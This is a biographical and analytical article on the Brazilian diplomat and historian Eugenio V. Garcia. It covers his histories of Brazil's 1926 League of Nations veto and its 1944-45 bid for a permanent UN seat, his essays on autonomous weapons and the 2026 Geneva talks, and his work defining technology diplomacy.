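# Eugenio V. Garcia: Brazilian diplomat, historian and writer on technology diplomacy and AI

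## His career in the Brazilian foreign ministry and his work as a historian

Eugenio Vargas Garcia, born in Niterói in 1967, is a Brazilian career diplomat and historian. He has written archival histories of Brazil's dealings with the League of Nations and the United Nations. His later work covers military artificial intelligence and technology diplomacy, which is negotiation among states, companies, civil society and other groups over digital policy and new technologies.

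Garcia works for Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commonly called Itamaraty after the palace in Rio de Janeiro that housed it before the capital moved to Brasília. Much of the evidence in his books comes from the ministry's historical archive.

Garcia studied and later taught at the Rio Branco Institute, the academy where Brazil's foreign ministry, Itamaraty, trains its new diplomats. Recruits begin work in the ministry while they take the course, and *Por uma Academia Renovada*, a book on their training, proposes coordinating the two better.

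The Alexandre de Gusmão Foundation (FUNAG), a public foundation attached to Itamaraty since 1971, has published several of his works. It also publishes other books and research on foreign policy and runs a centre for diplomatic history. Garcia (2018), *Trajetória internacional do Brasil*, a FUNAG collection of his articles, carries a notice that the opinions in it are his own and not official. His histories are therefore not a guide to government policy, even when a state foundation publishes them.

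### Posts, teaching and books

Garcia's official United Nations biography, *Eugenio V. Garcia*, is the fullest outline of his postings up to 2018, but it gives no years for London, Mexico City or Asunción.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| Not stated | Embassy in London |
| Not stated; he was there by September 2003 | Embassy in Mexico City |
| 2005-2009 | Adviser to the foreign minister, Brasília |
| 2010-2011 | Mission to the United Nations, New York, on the team for Brazil's Security Council term |
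| Not stated; probably between 2011 and 2014 | Embassy in Asunción |
| 2014-2015 | Adviser to the deputy foreign minister, Brasília |
| 2015-2018 | Head of the ministry's United Nations Division |
| 73rd session (2018-2019) | Senior adviser to the president of the UN General Assembly |
| Afterwards | Conakry, Guinea |
| Afterwards | San Francisco, as deputy consul general and technology diplomat |
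| Afterwards | Brasília, as director of the ministry's science and technology department |

The estimates for Mexico City and Asunción are based on his book *Entre América e Europa* ("Between America and Europe", 2006). He signed its acknowledgements in Mexico City in September 2003, and its note on the author lists London and Mexico City but not yet Asunción.

The book is also his doctoral thesis, which he defended in 2001 under the historian Amado Luiz Cervo and published with small changes of style and layout. Garcia had earlier taken a first degree in international relations at the University of Brasília, then a master's in history there in 1994 with a dissertation on Brazil in the League of Nations. He spent the academic year 1999-2000 as a visiting research associate at Oxford's Centre for Brazilian Studies. In 2004-2005 he taught the social and economic history of Brazil at the National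 Autonomous University of Mexico, and he has been a professor at the Rio Branco Institute.

By 2018 he had published seven books:

- *O Brasil e a Liga das Nações (1919-1926)*, on Brazil in the League of Nations: the university press of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) with FUNAG, 2000.
- *Cronologia das relações internacionais do Brasil*, a chronology of Brazil's international relations, in print by 2006.
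- *Entre América e Europa*, on foreign policy in the 1920s: University of Brasília press with FUNAG, 2006.
- *Diplomacia brasileira e política externa*, a collection of historical documents from 1493 to 2008: Contraponto, a publisher in Rio de Janeiro, 2008.
- *O sexto membro permanente*, "The sixth permanent member", on Brazil and the creation of the UN: Contraponto, 2011.
- *Conselho de Segurança das Nações Unidas*, on the UN Security Council, in print by 2018.
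- *Trajetória internacional do Brasil*, selected articles: FUNAG, 2018.

Historians had neglected Brazilian diplomacy in the 1920s when Garcia began studying it. The decade falls between two celebrated figures, the Baron of Rio Branco, foreign minister until his death in 1912, and Getúlio Vargas, who came to power in 1930. In a 1958 book, Hélio Jaguaribe dismissed the diplomacy of the years between them as ornamental. In the 1960s José Honório Rodrigues described it as submission to Washington, a charge that Garcia points out was based on a single telegram from 1912. In response, Garcia went to the archives in Brazil, the United States and Britain. He didn't fix his hypotheses before reading the documents, because he wanted the evidence to be able to change them.

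### The League of Nations and the veto of 1926

The victors of the First World War set up the League of Nations to keep the peace. Its Council had permanent seats for great powers and temporary seats for other states. Brazil held a temporary seat from the start, and the Assembly of all members re-elected it every year. From 1923 President Artur Bernardes's government campaigned for a permanent seat, and in 1924 it gave its delegation in Geneva the rank of an embassy, which no other country had done. France, Italy and Japan responded cordially, but Britain would accept only great powers as permanent members.

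Germany's planned entry into the League of Nations gave Brazil an opening to renew its claim to a permanent Council seat. In the Locarno treaties of October 1925, Germany, France and Belgium accepted their common frontiers, with Britain and Italy as guarantors. The treaties could take effect only once Germany had joined the League, and the other signatories had verbally promised it a permanent Council seat. Brazil had already told Berlin in December 1924 that it had no objection in principle. But after Poland, with tacit French support, claimed a permanent seat in February 1926, Spain and Brazil revived their own claims, and Germany insisted on entering alone. The Council decided by unanimity, so any one member could block a new permanent seat.

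Brazil's foreign minister, Félix Pacheco, thought the German position was aimed at Brazil. Garcia considers this a plain misreading, since Berlin was worried about Poland. Pacheco asked his chief delegate in Geneva, Afrânio de Melo Franco, about retaliating with a veto. Melo Franco opposed the idea because Brazil had given its word in 1924 and a veto would wreck the Locarno treaties and bring worldwide condemnation on Brazil.

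Bernardes overruled Melo Franco. On 5 March he ordered a vote against any new permanent member unless Brazil and Spain also got seats, and summed up the matter as "to win or not to lose". A week later Melo Franco tried again, warning that Brazil's credit in London would suffer and proposing that Brazil leave the League instead. Bernardes answered that the public now believed national dignity was at stake. In the last days Sweden and Czechoslovakia offered to give up their temporary seats, which would have made room for Poland. The British and French ambassadors went to see Bernardes, and the Latin American delegations asked Brazil in writing to reconsider. On 17 March Melo Franco told the Assembly that his instructions were irrevocable, which delayed Germany's admission.

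The neighbours had already been cool towards Brazil after the Pan-American Conference of 1923, which Garcia (2003) examined in *A diplomacia dos armamentos em Santiago*. Brazil believed it was strategically weaker than its rivals and wanted to remain free to rearm. The talks on naval arms ended in deadlock and left Brazil almost alone in the region. Three years later, it claimed to speak for the continent, though the other countries had not asked it to.

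Historians disagree about who was to blame for the failure in Geneva. European historians have mostly held that the Locarno powers had reached a deal and that Brazil wrecked it. Several Brazilian historians have replied that no deal existed and that the veto gave the Europeans a convenient way to hide their own quarrel. Garcia accepts that there was a deal, but thinks it was a poor one that would have caused trouble for France and Germany later. He argues that Poland's candidacy caused the crisis and Brazil's threat complicated it. The veto then let the powers postpone what they could not settle and blame Brazil. He rejects the idea that the British and French foreign ministers, Austen Chamberlain and Aristide Briand, had planned from the beginning to use Brazil in this way.

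Some of Garcia's best evidence that the Europeans were relieved comes from Melo Franco, who cabled home on 25 March that the Assembly had been a "ridiculous comedy" and that Briand had told him Brazil had saved the situation. Melo Franco had just publicly carried out an order he thought disastrous, so he had good reason to want it to look useful. But a British politician shared the suspicion. Garcia reports from the diplomatic correspondence that the Labour leader Ramsay MacDonald, speaking in the House of Commons, accused the delegates of clutching at Brazil's objection like a drowning man at a straw. MacDonald led the opposition to Chamberlain's government, so he too had an interest. The compromise reading still holds up fairly well, because it requires only that the Europeans found the veto convenient once it came.

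Brazil withdrew from the League within three months. A League commission took up a British plan to hold the Council elections early, which would have allowed the Assembly to remove Brazil from the Council before the next vote on Germany. The plan also created temporary seats open to indefinite re-election, meant to satisfy Spain, Poland and Brazil. Before the second reading, Brazil gave up its Council seat on 10 June, and on 12 June Pacheco telegraphed the League's secretary-general that Brazil was leaving the organization. Melo Franco, whose instructions covered only giving up the seat, protested that nobody had consulted him. Germany joined the League in September with a permanent Council seat.

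Garcia's book on the 1920s gives more weight to Bernardes and domestic politics than his earlier article did. The president governed under a state of siege, with censorship and military revolts, and he left himself no way to retreat by treating the seat as all or nothing. The British ambassador reported that Bernardes wanted to distract the public from his "dark" record. The ambassador was not impartial, since London was furious, but Garcia has other evidence. About 3,000 people gathered to cheer the president after the veto, but most were civil servants whom the organisers had brought in by special train. Leaving the League was more popular, because the opposition newspapers had been demanding it for months. Melo Franco's warning about credit also came true when Chamberlain fought a loan that London bankers were considering and Brazil turned to New York.

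For this work Garcia used the telegrams in Itamaraty's archive, Melo Franco's papers in the National Library and the Rio press. For the book he also used British and American diplomatic files.

### The "sixth permanent member", 1944-1945

Brazil came close to the same ambition again when the Allies designed the United Nations, and this time the idea came from Washington. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted "Four Policemen" (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) to keep the peace, each with duties in its own region. France was added later. Roosevelt also considered Brazil for Latin America, since it was a wartime ally and he had met its president, Vargas, twice and liked him.

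Garcia reconstructs, almost day by day, what happened to the idea of giving Brazil a permanent seat on the Security Council. On 28 August 1944, at the Dumbarton Oaks conference in Washington, the American delegate Edward Stettinius mentioned a possible sixth permanent seat. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, asked which country he had in mind, and an American adviser said it might be Brazil. Nobody had consulted Brazil. The British and the Soviets opposed the proposal, and within three days Stettinius's own delegation had turned against it too.

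The Americans objected partly because a sixth permanent seat would require a Council of thirteen to keep elected members in the majority, and they expected Roosevelt to reject that number as unlucky. They also doubted Brazil's military capacity. Roosevelt gave way after a long argument, remarking that Brazil was still a card up his sleeve, and Stettinius withdrew the suggestion on 3 September.

In Rio, Vargas's government asked a commission of jurists and diplomats for advice, and most of those present at its meeting on 20 October opposed a bid. They feared the financial and military burdens and were sure the powers would refuse. Garcia thinks the memory of 1926 influenced the sceptics, though one member, Levi Carneiro, drew the opposite lesson and argued that consistency obliged Brazil to try again. Vargas settled on what Garcia calls an indirect candidacy. Brazil would ask for a permanent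 seat for Latin America without naming a country, and trust Washington to ensure that Brazil got it.

By then the US position had changed. Stettinius became secretary of state at the end of November, and on 18 December he instructed the embassy in Rio that the United States would support Brazil only for a non-permanent seat. Garcia found no sign that Roosevelt raised the matter at the Yalta summit in February 1945. Roosevelt died in April, two weeks before the San Francisco conference that adopted the UN Charter. Brazil still proposed its amendment for Latin America at the conference, but withdrew it on 14 May before it could be voted down. In January 1946 Brazil won election to a non-permanent seat.

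Garcia argues that each of the powers had its own reason to refuse Brazil a permanent seat. Britain could hardly back Brazil while leaving out Canada and Australia, which had fought alongside it since the start of the war. The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with Brazil and expected it to vote with the United States. Garcia finds the official argument that permanent members had to be great powers selective, because China and France got seats when a stronger ally insisted, even though the Chinese government controlled only a fraction of its territory and France had barely emerged from occupation. Brazil had relied entirely on American sponsorship, and its value to Washington fell as the war ended and the air bases in its north-east mattered less.

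The article's title, which says that Brazil "almost" became a permanent member, overstates how close it came. The proposal was formally under consideration for six days, and Garcia calls it a trial balloon that nobody in Washington had prepared. His account of how the proposal failed is better supported, since he compares American diplomatic papers and the Stettinius diaries with British files, Itamaraty's records and Vargas's telegrams. His account of Soviet motives is more inferential, because his notes cite no Soviet archive.

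In the introduction to the 2018 collection, he suggests that observers tend to blame such disappointments on bad strategy or poor execution, when often the expectation was unrealistic from the start. This explanation fits 1945 better than 1926, when Brazil's own delegate had told the president exactly what would go wrong.

Cyro de Freitas-Valle appears in both stories. In 1926 he wrote in a São Paulo newspaper that Brazil had torpedoed Locarno, but that the great powers had first stabbed it in the back. In 1944 he sided with those who wanted a permanent seat, and the next year he was a delegate in San Francisco. Garcia wrote the chapter on him, "Cyro de Freitas-Valle: United Nations, Brazil first", for Pimentel's *Pensamento Diplomático Brasileiro* (2013), a FUNAG work on the people who made Brazilian foreign policy between 1750 and 1964, also available in English as *Brazilian Diplomatic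 Thought*.

### What reviewers have said

The most substantial criticism of Garcia's book is in *Brazilian Foreign Policy of the 1920s*, a 2025 article in the journal *CEBRI-Revista* that uses the book as its main reference. The article credits him with showing how much initiative there was in a decade that earlier writers had judged by the disputes of their own time. It objects to his division between a European pole of concrete interests and great-power ambition and an American pole of law and principle, arguing that this implies a government can pursue interests without principles, though it acknowledges that Garcia sees the complications.

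Garcia's own account of 1926 partly supports the objection. Melo Franco defended Brazil's claim to a seat as fair representation for the Americas, while Bernardes wanted prestige, and the two motives are hard to separate. The article's praise is a weaker test of Garcia's work because the article takes most of its facts about the League from him and cannot check them independently.

The sociologist Vilarinho (2020), in *Resenha*, a review of the 2018 collection, called it valuable for teachers, students and researchers, and observed that its articles do not form a single argument. Garcia acknowledges this in his introduction, explaining that he wrote the pieces on different occasions over many years and gathered them because readers could no longer find them. Vilarinho mostly summarises the contents part by part and does not discuss the disputes over the 1926 veto or the sixth seat.

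## United Nations work and his first writings on military AI

Before he worked on the UN Security Council, Garcia had published a history of Brazil's failed bid for a permanent seat on the Council of the League of Nations, its predecessor. Brazil held one of the Security Council's ten elected two-year seats in 2010-2011, and Garcia was deputy political coordinator of the team that handled it at the Brazilian mission in New York.

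A mission's political coordinator handles the Council's daily business, such as the monthly programme of work and the drafts that other members circulate. The deputy shares that work, but neither decides how the country votes. The government in Brasília decided to vote against new sanctions on Iran in June 2010 and to abstain in March 2011, when the Council authorised military action in Libya. Garcia had first-hand experience of the Council by the time he published his book on it.

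From 2018 Garcia worked for the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. He served two of its presidents, María Fernanda Espinosa of Ecuador (73rd session, 2018-2019) and Tijjani Muhammad-Bande of Nigeria (74th session, 2019-2020). The president holds office for one session, about a year, chairs the debates, and appoints ambassadors to broker agreement on difficult texts. Advisers in the president's office work for the whole Assembly, even when they are diplomats of a member state.

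In Espinosa's office he led the team on peace and security, humanitarian and legal affairs. His second United Nations biography, for the 74th session, describes a narrower job as senior adviser on peace and security. He led work on peacekeeping, cybersecurity, relations with the Security Council and the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which deals with decolonization and special political questions. He was also the office's liaison with the group of Latin American and Caribbean states.

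### The turn to artificial intelligence

Both biographies list artificial intelligence among his research interests, so he had taken it up by the end of the 73rd session in September 2019. None of his seven books was about technology. His job is the most likely reason for the change. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, raise questions of security, humanitarian protection and law, and his team covered all three.

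Garcia's first articles on military AI came out in August 2019. One, in FUNAG's foreign policy journal, *Cadernos de Política Exterior*, dealt with the challenges that AI poses for international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war. The same issue opened with an article by Ernesto Araújo, then Brazil's foreign minister, on what he called "globalism", which he publicly criticized. Garcia was arguing for more UN diplomacy at the time, which is a good reason not to read his articles as the ministry's position.

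The other article was for the United Nations University, the UN's research institution. In *AI & Global Governance*, Garcia (2019) first warned that software fails, that enemies can hack it, and that extremist groups could get hold of the weapons. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Garcia also doubted that a machine could understand enough of a situation to make either judgement.

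He then described what armed forces hope to gain from autonomous weapons, which could go where soldiers cannot, clear mines, carry out rescues and cost less than the alternatives. Hundreds of small drones loaded with explosives would be very hard to stop. But a weapon that reacts faster than people can think might turn a false alarm into a battle, and a commander might be unable to call off an attack unless a human was still involved in operating the weapon.

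Garcia was more cautious in the article about remedies than about dangers. He noted that campaigners wanted a ban on autonomous weapons and that others preferred a moratorium, which would give governments time to see how the technology developed, but he didn't choose between them. He insisted on human control over the use of force and urged every state to join the discussion, including those in the Global South (loosely, developing countries). In 2025 he extended this interest in the UN's role into proposals for technology governance.

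### "Killed by algorithms"

Garcia centred his argument on the Global South in "Killed by algorithms", an essay he wrote from Conakry, the capital of Guinea, where he was posted after New York. The newest dated item in its notes is from 29 March 2021, so he finished it no earlier than that day. He signed it as a diplomat and researcher and said the opinions were his own.

The essay begins with the arms race. Governments that fear falling behind want results quickly, and Garcia argues that this pushes them to neglect moral, legal and safety standards. He gives no example of a government skipping a test for this reason, so his claim depends on the incentives being as strong as he believes.

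He next argues that such weapons will probably be used first in poor countries. Most strategic writing is about the United States, China and Russia, but he thinks a war between great powers is a distant prospect. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that their owners hesitate to use them, whereas military AI comes in many sizes and degrees, so a commander can nearly always find a version that seems to suit the occasion. Special forces will be among the first units to receive it, and they often operate covertly in troubled regions, outside the usual rules of engagement. A government that risks none of its own soldiers will also find it easier to order an attack, especially on a country that cannot retaliate.

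Defenders of these weapons reply that machines would make war less cruel. Garcia calls this the "argument of benevolence". As he summarises it, machines are faster and more precise than soldiers and feel no fear, fatigue or desire for revenge.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has put the case more strongly. He argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who is in front of it, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It can combine information from many sensors before acting, and it would not distort new information to fit prior expectations. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report their abuses. Arkin compares robots with how people actually behave in war, which includes committing many crimes. He thinks machines could eventually do better than that, though not perfectly, and he has favoured a moratorium until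 they can.

Garcia first replies that nobody knows whether AI would be so competent in a volatile setting. An enemy will try to trick the machine into hitting the wrong target, and bias in its software could lead it to mistake civilians for fighters. He adds that AI flexible enough to understand the wider context was still a long way off. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants to deploy the weapons now, but a weak one to Arkin, whose claim is conditional on the technology improving. The answer also weakens as AI gets better, although deliberate deception would remain a problem because the enemy can improve too.

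The second reply is that the people under attack have no part in calculating the risk. A commander planning an attack estimates the danger to his own side. If a machine eliminates that danger, the only losses left to consider are the civilian deaths that the attacker has decided in advance to accept. Garcia writes that to the people under attack, the promise that AI weapons save lives can look like an excuse for intervention.

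This is his best point, because it separates the harm done by each attack from the number of attacks. If autonomous weapons halve the civilian deaths in an average strike but governments order three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. Garcia could therefore be right that the weapons make war more harmful even if Arkin is right that they make each strike less so. But Garcia gives no figures for how far the threshold for using force would fall, and the same objection applies to missiles and to drones with a distant human pilot. His argument is against fighting at a distance, and autonomy makes that problem worse only as far as it makes such fighting cheaper or easier.

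Garcia's third reply would apply even if machines proved more accurate than soldiers. He holds that a moral decision belongs to the person who makes it. Even if an AI became a full moral agent, it would be separate from that person, who would still give up their own responsibility by handing it the decision. He also thinks the pain of killing restrains war by making it politically harder to wage.

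Refusing a more accurate weapon could lead to more civilian deaths, many of them perhaps in the countries Garcia wants to protect. In his 2019 article, he accepted that robots might save noncombatants but still called delegating decisions to them a serious renunciation. Whether a reader agrees depends on how much weight they give human judgement when it produces worse results. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that states agree on a narrower principle, that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because machines cannot be held to account. A state could satisfy that principle by answering for what its weapons do, without a person judging each attack.

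The essay ends with the danger of "algorithmic hegemony". Garcia warns that if the gap in military AI grows wide enough, the leading powers could gain a superiority like the one European armies once had over the peoples they colonised. This is hard to reconcile with his fear that insurgents and extremist groups will get hold of the same weapons. His 2019 remark about cheap swarms of small drones also suggests that weaker forces could afford some of this technology. A lasting hegemony would require the most effective systems to remain expensive or hard to copy, and he doesn't show that they will.

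### Where the weapons were first used

Libya is the earliest widely cited case. In March 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones in 2020 against commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any of them had chosen its own target, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to approve every attack.

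The war in Libya closely matches the setting Garcia forecast, since it was a civil war in a developing country and foreign states armed both sides. It fits his explanation less well, because he had expected advanced militaries to try out the weapons on missions abroad, while in Libya a middle power's drones supported a local government on its own territory. The fighting also took place about a year before he wrote the essay, which doesn't mention it, so it supports his view of where the risk lay more than his ability to predict it.

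The war in Ukraine is harder to reconcile with the essay. Garcia had written that the most immediate risk was in small wars, insurgencies and proxy conflicts, but Ukraine is fighting a large conventional war in Europe against a nuclear power. It has also used cheap drones to hold off a much stronger army, which counts against the idea that military AI only widens the gap between strong and weak.

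Later reports partly support him. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports alarm over the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. Outsiders can rarely tell from wreckage or video whether a person approved a strike, so nobody can say with confidence where the first fully autonomous attack happened. Garcia was right that developing countries would be among the early battlefields, but the evidence does not show that they came first or that great powers chose them as a testing ground.

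### The negotiations in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. A group of governmental experts took over the work in 2017. The group decides by consensus, so one country can block a decision, just as Brazil blocked Germany's permanent seat on the League of Nations Council in 1926.

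In 2023 the treaty's members gave the group from 2024 to 2026 to draft the elements of an instrument, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. As Bruun and colleagues explain, support has grown for a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law and restrict all others. States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

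They also spent much of 2025 arguing over what counts as an autonomous weapon. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description, while most states feared the word would exclude weapons that only injure people or damage property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target. Most other governments thought that selecting a target includes identifying it, and that requiring identification separately could make the rules too narrow.

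The dispute closest to Garcia's own concerns is over human control. Most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which allows the degree of control to vary with the circumstances. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hold that humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control. The United States regards it as useful guidance for obeying the law, but not as a legal requirement in itself. On the American view, a state could lawfully use a weapon without that control if it met the existing rules in some other way.

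In September 2025 Brazil's government spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, though their statement left open whether the result should bind them. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Before the treaty's review conference that November, Brazil joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that negotiations begin.

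At the conference, about 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, says in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had refused the word "negotiate".

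Thöni called the result a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

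In 2019 Garcia listed the ways the Geneva talks might end: more discussion, a political declaration, a code of conduct or a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The November decision is somewhere between the first and the last, since governments now have to write an instrument but have not agreed to make it binding. He also cited chemical weapons, which armies once used and most governments now condemn, as evidence that states can change their positions, though the main military powers have not yet changed theirs on autonomous weapons.

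States that want a treaty could pursue one in another forum. The General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by vote, held its first consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, with 96 states taking part. Supporters could also negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Either route would avoid the consensus rule, which lets any country block a decision, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the leading developers of these weapons could stay out.

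## Technology diplomacy in San Francisco

Garcia was still in Conakry at the end of March 2021. He then became Brazil's deputy consul general in San Francisco, and by mid-2022 he was writing from California. He was still there in 2023, when he discussed artificial intelligence for FUNAG's *Building the Digital Future*, a series of conversations between diplomats and specialists. By the time he took part in another conversation in the series, on digital government, he had moved to the ministry's science and technology department in Brasília.

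Garcia was deputy consul general in San Francisco. He also headed science, technology and innovation at the consulate, according to *Technology and International Politics in the Digital Age*, an event page from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI. FUNAG calls him "Minister", a career rank in the Brazilian foreign service just below ambassador. In his own byline, he described himself informally as "Tech Diplomat to Silicon Valley". Others, including the World Economic Forum, called him Brazil's "Tech Ambassador", but he did not hold an ambassador's post in San Francisco.

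This confusion over titles is common in technology diplomacy, where they often don't match diplomatic ranks. *Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area*, a 2023 study by Ittelson and Rauchbauer for the training and research organisation DiploFoundation, explains that governments choose such titles to show companies how seriously they take the job. Brazil simply gave the role of technology envoy to its deputy consul general.

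### Why governments send diplomats to Silicon Valley

In 2017 Denmark became the first country to appoint an ambassador to the technology industry, Casper Klynge. It created the post because it thought some companies had become as powerful as many states. His office had a worldwide mandate and staff in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing. Its diplomats talk to companies about disinformation, privacy, tax and responsible AI. Denmark also argues for global rules that would make large technology companies accept more responsibility for their effects on society.

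Other governments followed, and by February 2023 about 20 of the more than 70 consulates in the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Silicon Valley, had a technology envoy, according to Buckup and Canazza's World Economic Forum article *What is tech diplomacy and why does it matter?* Their count includes both acting and formal envoys, so not all 20 governments had necessarily copied the Danish office.

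Ittelson and Rauchbauer interviewed 37 technology diplomats and company contacts and found several ways of organising the work. France, Australia and Denmark have ambassadors with global mandates. Britain and Canada give the title of technology envoy to their consul general in San Francisco. Switzerland has a digital ambassador in Bern and a technology ambassador in San Francisco. Austria's foreign ministry shares a San Francisco office with the country's trade and investment bodies, while Ireland's consulate mainly tries to attract companies to Ireland. Brazil's arrangement was closest to the British and Canadian ones, except that its envoy was the deputy consul general.

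Companies liked the Danish arrangement partly because it gave them one person to contact. With other governments, they often could not tell who was responsible for what, and some of the diplomats they met had little influence on policy at home. The companies also did not consider trade and investment promotion to be technology diplomacy. By that standard, much of what Brazil's technology offices do would not count as technology diplomacy.

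Rauchbauer, a co-author of the study, had some reason to find the work important, having co-founded the Tech Diplomacy Network, a group for envoys in the Bay Area that began in February 2023 with DiploFoundation as a partner. But the study also reports evidence against having a local office. The discussions with the most effect on global rules were happening in New York, Geneva, Washington and Brussels, and the pandemic had moved many conversations with companies online. The study says the Bay Area might even lose its leading position, though the growth of AI companies there has since made that much less likely.

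Garcia was more concerned about the countries that had no diplomats in San Francisco. Ittelson and Rauchbauer counted 43 technology diplomacy offices from Europe and 14 from Asia and the Pacific, and found few from poorer countries. At a UN science event, Garcia said that diplomats from those countries "come from a different reality" because the digital revolution has left out many of their citizens (Cheney 2022, *Why more lower-income nations are engaging in tech diplomacy*). Without them, envoys from other countries decide which problems to raise with the companies.

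### What the Brazilian section does

Garcia's consulate had a science, technology and innovation section (SECTEC). Brazil had 55 of these sections in its embassies and consulates by 2023. They look for research partners, promote Brazilian technology and follow other countries' policies. The ministry calls this work innovation diplomacy.

The Consulate General of Brazil in San Francisco (2025) described one such job in a cable to Brasília, written after Garcia had left. For four days in September 2025, members of Congress working on Brazil's AI bill and officials from three states visited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, NVIDIA and xAI. The head of the section went with them to most of the meetings. The section and Brazil's finance ministry also arranged a meeting at Credo AI, an AI governance start-up, where the legislators discussed audits, how to allocate risk and what developers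 should disclose about their data. They found this meeting particularly useful for revising the bill.

The companies used the visit to press their views on Brazilian legislation. Apple had no objection to the AI bill but opposed another that would place special duties on large digital platforms. It warned that having to open its systems to other companies could keep some features off the market. The consul general, Ronaldo Costa Filho, noted that Apple had framed its objection as protecting users' data, but that such rules could also expose the company's trade secrets.

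Anthropic suggested that the law should fill gaps left by existing regulators. It also favoured compulsory "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. Costa Filho observed that OpenAI had largely similar policies. He concluded that Brazil could write such requirements into law without driving either company away or harming Brazilian start-ups building on models that already met them.

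This advice was useful to a legislature deciding how strict to be, but it relied heavily on the companies' accounts of their own safety practices, which the delegation could not check in a four-day visit. The free-market caucus that led the delegation was also likely to be receptive to arguments for lighter rules. An envoy in Silicon Valley can give legislators better access to companies, but this also makes it easier for the companies to reach them.

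### The 2022 definition

In a short essay for the think tank Beyond the Horizon, Garcia defined technology diplomacy as international relations, dialogue and negotiation among states, companies, civil society and other groups over "global digital policy and emerging technological issues". He thought people were using too many overlapping terms, often interchangeably.

The September 2025 visit can illustrate his four terms. The first two examples in the table are hypothetical, and the others come from the cable.

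| Term | What Garcia includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E-diplomacy | Diplomats' use of electronic tools, such as social media and other online platforms | The consulate announces the visit on Instagram |
| Cyber diplomacy | Security in cyberspace, including norms of behaviour and the defence of critical infrastructure | The delegation asks a company about attacks by foreign hackers |
| Digital diplomacy | E-diplomacy, cyber diplomacy and other internet matters, such as privacy, disinformation and data flows | NVIDIA discusses where governments should store their data |
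| Technology diplomacy | Digital diplomacy and other new technologies, such as semiconductors, robotics and synthetic biology | The robot maker 1X presents its humanoid robot |

Garcia made technology diplomacy the widest term for two reasons. The first was that narrower terms leave out important subjects. A diplomat who deals only with the internet would miss synthetic biology, and one who deals only with security would miss most of the economic uses of AI. The second was the range of people involved. Denmark had begun by opening a dialogue with large technology companies, but Garcia thought technology diplomats should also work with universities, civil society and the media, and look for partnerships that help economic and social development at home.

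In the essay, Garcia also distinguishes the character of diplomacy from its nature. Its character is how diplomats work, including their skills and resources, and this changes with technology. Video calls have replaced some journeys, for example, although he expected diplomats to keep meeting in person for hard negotiations. Its nature is its unchanging purpose, which is to organise peaceful relations between separate groups of people. He takes the idea of separateness from the scholar Paul Sharp and traces diplomacy back to the Palaeolithic, long before there were states. He can therefore count a conversation with a company or a charity as diplomacy.

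He concludes that robots will not replace diplomats in the near future, because diplomacy is about relations between people. But his distinction does little to support that prediction. If software took over most of the drafting and bargaining, he could still call that a change of character, because humans would be setting the goals. The distinction therefore explains what he thinks diplomacy is for, but a foreign ministry couldn't use it to predict which jobs its people will keep.

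### How others have used it

The definition spread quickly. Buckup and Canazza used it to explain the field to the World Economic Forum's readers, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's guide *Techdiplomacy in the Indo-Pacific* also used it to explain the field. Some of this early attention came from people who already worked with Garcia. The Forum, for instance, helped launch the Tech Diplomacy Network, in which he took part. The Australian guide is a better sign that others found the definition useful.

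Ittelson and Rauchbauer also quote Garcia, but he treats digital diplomacy as part of technology diplomacy, while they treat technology diplomacy as the part of digital diplomacy that deals with private technology companies. Garcia's definition includes the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, because states are negotiating over a new technology. Ittelson and Rauchbauer's would leave out most of the talks, because companies are not the main participants.

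*Studying Tech Diplomacy* (Bjola and Kornprobst, 2025) introduces a collection of articles that includes one by Garcia. Bjola and Kornprobst call his definition "a valuable first attempt" but want to know more about the scope and depth of technology diplomacy, meaning how many subjects and participants it involves and how much technical expertise it requires. They also want a clearer account of how it relates to neighbouring fields, including science diplomacy, which Garcia's scheme leaves out. The omission matters because an agreement to share a quantum computing laboratory could be science diplomacy, technology diplomacy or both, and his essay offers no way to decide.

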